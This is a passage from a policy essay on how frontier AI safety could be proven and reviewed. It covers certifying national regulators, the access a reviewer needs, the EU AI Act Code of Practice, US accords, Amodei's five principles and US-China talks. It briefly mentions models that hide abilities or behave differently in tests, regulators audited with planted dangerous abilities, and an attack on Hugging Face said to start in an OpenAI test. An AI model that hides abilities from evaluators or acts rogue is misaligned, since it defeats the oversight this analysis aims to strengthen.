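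An international body that judged every case would prevent developers from shopping for the most lenient national regulator. The closest working example is the European Medicines Agency. National experts assess a new drug, the agency's committee gives one opinion, and the European Commission issues one decision for the whole EU. The member states share a legal system and a court, and none of them regards the others as military rivals. An AI agency that included the United States and China would have neither advantage. A mistaken approval by a single agency would also apply everywhere, whereas separate national reviews give several teams a chance to notice the problem.

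### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose a design between these two. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own developers. The scientists who met in Beijing supported a similar idea, with access to global markets depending on an international audit of each country's rules. The proposal works in four steps:

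1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its law and sets up a regulator.
3. The organisation audits the state, checking that its laws match the standards and that its regulator can enforce them.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chain. They may also stop selling those countries advanced chips.

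As an example of such standards, Trager and colleagues suggest that a country license training runs above about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A company would tell the regulator about its data, training procedure and hardware before it built the system, and the company or a third party would evaluate the risks. Their proposal is compatible with many standards of proof, so states would still have to choose one. MIRI's agreement would ban all training above the same number of operations.

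The model comes mainly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short of ICAO's standards. In shipping, states can detain vessels from countries that break the rules or bar those vessels from their ports. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, also examines whether each country's laws work. It scores each country on 11 outcomes and publishes lists of those with weak controls.

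Punishing a treaty violator often harms the states that do it, so each prefers to leave the job to others. The trade rule is meant to solve this problem. Trager and colleagues would make the import and export bans a condition of certification. Every member's law would then apply the bans automatically, and a government would have to spend political capital to avoid enforcing them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major states could start the organisation and draw others in through trade.

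This pressure is weakest on the countries that build the most advanced models. Members could shut out a small country's AI products with little disruption, but if the United States stayed outside, they would have to give up software that their own companies use every day. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few key markets left, others could follow. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the rule, because they cannot see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part.

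Certifying a regulator also does not show that any particular model is safe, because a certified regulator can still approve a bad safety case. Auditors could test how well regulators detect dangers without learning any company's secrets. They could give every regulator the same five research models, each with a dangerous ability planted in it, and count how many each regulator found. A regulator that catches half of such models would find all five only 3 per cent of the time, while one that catches 95 per cent would do so 77 per cent of the time. The planted abilities would have to resemble real ones, which nobody can guarantee.

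### What a reviewer needs to see

Under all three designs, someone has to examine the developer's evidence directly. Some evaluations need only the model's answers, while others need access to its internal workings or its training environment.

| Access | What the reviewer can check | Why a developer or its government might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The model without its safeguards | How well it does the dangerous task | The reviewer's staff could misuse it, or learn which attacks it can carry out |
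| The model's internal workings | Whether it hides abilities or behaves differently in tests | Anyone who copies the weights has the model |
| Training code and records | Whether the developer trained and tested the model as it claims | Rivals could copy its methods |
| Staff | What the documents leave out, including internal disagreement | Employees know trade secrets |
| Logs of internal use | Whether there were incidents, or a stronger model that nobody declared | They may contain customers' data or embarrassing failures |

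Foreign reviewers cause more alarm than domestic ones. Trager and colleagues warn that states with weaker AI industries may use an international body to learn technological secrets, as some are believed to have done through the IAEA. They therefore want domestic regulators, rather than international inspectors, to deal with the companies. This protects the secrets, but foreign governments then have to trust a regulator they cannot observe.

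Some checks reduce the need for trust without exposing the weights. A reviewer can test a model that stays on the developer's computers and see only its answers. The developer can also fine-tune the model on examples the reviewer supplies and return the results. The developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the weights, to confirm that the released model is the one the reviewer tested. The fingerprint changes if any weight changes, and nobody can work out the weights from it. Inspectors could later recalculate it in a data centre if both sides trusted the computer doing the calculation.

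These methods can show which model a company tested and how it answered, but not whether staff raised concerns that their managers ignored. A reviewer looking for hidden abilities would also want to examine the model's internal workings, and giving outsiders more access to those makes the model easier to steal.

### American models and the British institute

In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, the government wanted to confirm the models were secure before partners received them. Another reason given was "Because they're American companies," as quoted in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

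The administration reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the original measure as a request, so the companies may have been legally free to ignore it. But the administration had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, so the company had good reason to take a request seriously.

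The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The two countries are close allies, and AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, yet it needed Washington's permission to see them. A Chinese or jointly run reviewer would probably have less success getting access. An international body that judged every case would have the same problem, since a government could stop a review by withholding the model.

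A burden of proof on developers would change the effect of such a refusal. If British law had required proof of safety before release, withholding the evidence would have kept the models off the British market. Because Britain has no such rule, the companies could have released their models there without AISI's tests. A treaty could require governments to give reviewers access within a fixed period and treat any model a government withheld as not proven safe.

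### What European law requires

Among the major AI markets, the EU has gone furthest towards making developers justify a model's safety. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

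The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies may sign it or show in another way that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer has to define in advance what level of risk it considers acceptable, and proceed only if the model stays within that level. It must send a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must include:

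- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed
- any reports from independent outside evaluators.

This is close to a safety case, but the developer can release the model without waiting for anyone to accept it, so the model would already be in use if the report turned out to be weak. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later.

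The developer also sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could submit equally careful reports and accept very different levels of danger. The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed. This exemption is a version of the most lenient of the five standards, comparison with existing models, although the earlier model must have been assessed.

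After release, the burden of proof shifts to the Commission. It can demand information, test the model, require further safeguards if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and have the model withdrawn. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to write honest reports, but they do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

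CNA reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt this, because it began in one of OpenAI's own tests. A safety report due when a model goes on sale comes too late for an accident during development. The EU could cover such cases by requiring the report before a company first uses a powerful model internally.

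### What American companies have accepted

American federal rules require much less. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. The only purpose the order sets for the 30 days is to decide whether a model falls under the framework.

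The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has separate agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before deployment. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the centre's work would connect to the order. A developer could therefore hand over a model, wait 30 days and release it without having shown anything about its safety.

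On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month that Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police" AI development. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. CNA notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Because the accord leaves each company to decide how safe is safe enough, a company can pass the audit by following its own procedures, even if they are weak.

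Companies can also withdraw promises they made to themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

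A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But a pause would usually set a company back most when the race is closest, so under the new policy Anthropic would be least likely to stop when its safeguards were under the greatest pressure. A rule binding every developer would remove the competitive reason to continue, at least within the countries that adopted it.

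Anthropic (2026) has since asked governments for such rules in a framework published in June. Developers would test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators and answer to the government. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. The government could block risky models.

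In September, Amodei went further on access and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that these outsiders would have offices, badges, company laptops and access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

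Embedded evaluators would solve much of the access problem, since they could read records and talk to staff without taking anything out of the building. They can notice that a company is ignoring its own tests, which a reviewer who sees only the finished report might miss. But they have no power to stop a release, and a company that hosts them voluntarily can ask them to leave. Their usefulness to the public also depends on what they may publish, and Christiano criticized METR's work at Anthropic on this point.

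### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his outline for American legislation on 30 November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes much of its wording. The law would require:

1. **Risk assessments** each time a company starts training a frontier model or begins to use one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents.
2. **Compulsory testing** by government agencies or organisations they license, with power to block releases, internal training and internal use.
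3. **Embedded evaluators** with roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit** on AI systems that improve their successors.
5. **Pacing**, so that capabilities do not advance faster than the safeguards.

The second and fifth principles differ on the burden of proof. Under the second, the government could block models "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public", after a defined administrative process. That wording would require the government to show that the risk was unacceptable. The fifth puts the burden on developers because, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, companies could not train or deploy increasingly capable systems unless they met corresponding safety standards.

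If the evidence was inconclusive, a regulator could stop the model under the fifth principle but not under the second, so Congress would have to decide which took priority. Congress would also have to set the safety standards, because a rule that requires safeguards to keep up with capabilities has little effect until someone can measure both.

Amodei suggests a speed limit under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. This would give evaluators time to examine each model, and it would slow development most when development was fastest. If a company produces a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait that no other work can overlap would cut its output from 2 generations a year to about 1.3. If AI assistance had shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would cut it from 12 generations a year to 3. However, the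 speed limit would not require any proof of safety, so a company could comply without doing any safety work during the wait.

Anthropic plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days. It also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay shows that a leading developer can voluntarily postpone a training run, but Anthropic chose the date and will judge for itself whether its safeguards have improved enough.

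Under the proposal, companies that followed the new rules would still be liable for harm under existing law. InfoCom adds that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Both provisions would help if regulators made mistakes, since a developer could not use official approval as a complete defence in court.

Critics doubt both the proposal and the company's commitment to it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports several objections. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, says the waiting periods are too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They expect companies to carry on as before "but now with a stamp of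 approval". Supporters of a moratorium make the same objection to any licensing system, but it is strongest against the second principle, which leaves the burden of proof with the government.

Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but questioned whether Anthropic would support a bill containing them. According to Common Dreams, he said the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Under that draft, the government would have had to prove the danger to a very high standard, which is nearly the opposite of requiring developers to demonstrate safety. Amodei now calls passing his principles one of his top priorities, so the company's position on the next serious bill will be better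 evidence of what it would support than the essay or its earlier lobbying.

OpenAI's statement on the same day asked developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards but did not settle what role governments would play, as Infocom notes. Congress may take up the subject after Democrats, who won the November midterms, take control of both chambers in January. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passed, so a law would need enough Republican votes to override it.

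### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would commit both countries to testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI systems improve their successors, which he compared to Cold War caps on missiles. Even the second would not require developers to demonstrate safety, because a government can agree to test a model without agreeing to block it if the results are unclear.

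So far the United States and China have mainly agreed to talk. After their summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

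On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Exchanging practices is useful because evaluators in both countries face the same problems with elicitation and rare failures. It does not require either country to share its results with the other, and it places no duty on companies.

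Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This restricts how armed forces may use AI but does not limit what companies may train. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which needs confirmation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

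In a speech at the APEC summit, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He accepted that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. In September, he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Xi has sounded more willing to cooperate. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control. But Beijing has not offered to limit what its own developers train, and it objects to American chip controls, which slow those developers down. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures when Washington tightened the controls shortly before the meeting.

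China is also setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. By August, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it, and Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. If it and a Western group ever both certified national regulators, each group could refuse the other's products. The trade rule in Trager and colleagues' proposal would then split the market in two and put little pressure on either side to raise its standards.

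Other governments have not made proof of safety their main concern either. In consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN's scientific panel declined to recommend policies to avoid politicising its evidence, so as it now works, it could not judge a safety case.

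In October, the roughly 400 scientists who wanted frontier models kept isolated at first also called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. The body could check whether a laboratory had followed agreed rules for isolating a model without having to judge whether the model was safe. The rules for the register could also specify which incidents a government must report, which the United States and China have left vague.

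Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The exchange Bessent described could produce a modest result without a treaty, such as one jointly written test for a biological or cyber capability. Each government would ask its own developers to run the test before release, and neither would have to hand over a model or accept the other's verdict. If developers also published their scores, each country could see whether the other's companies were taking the test seriously.
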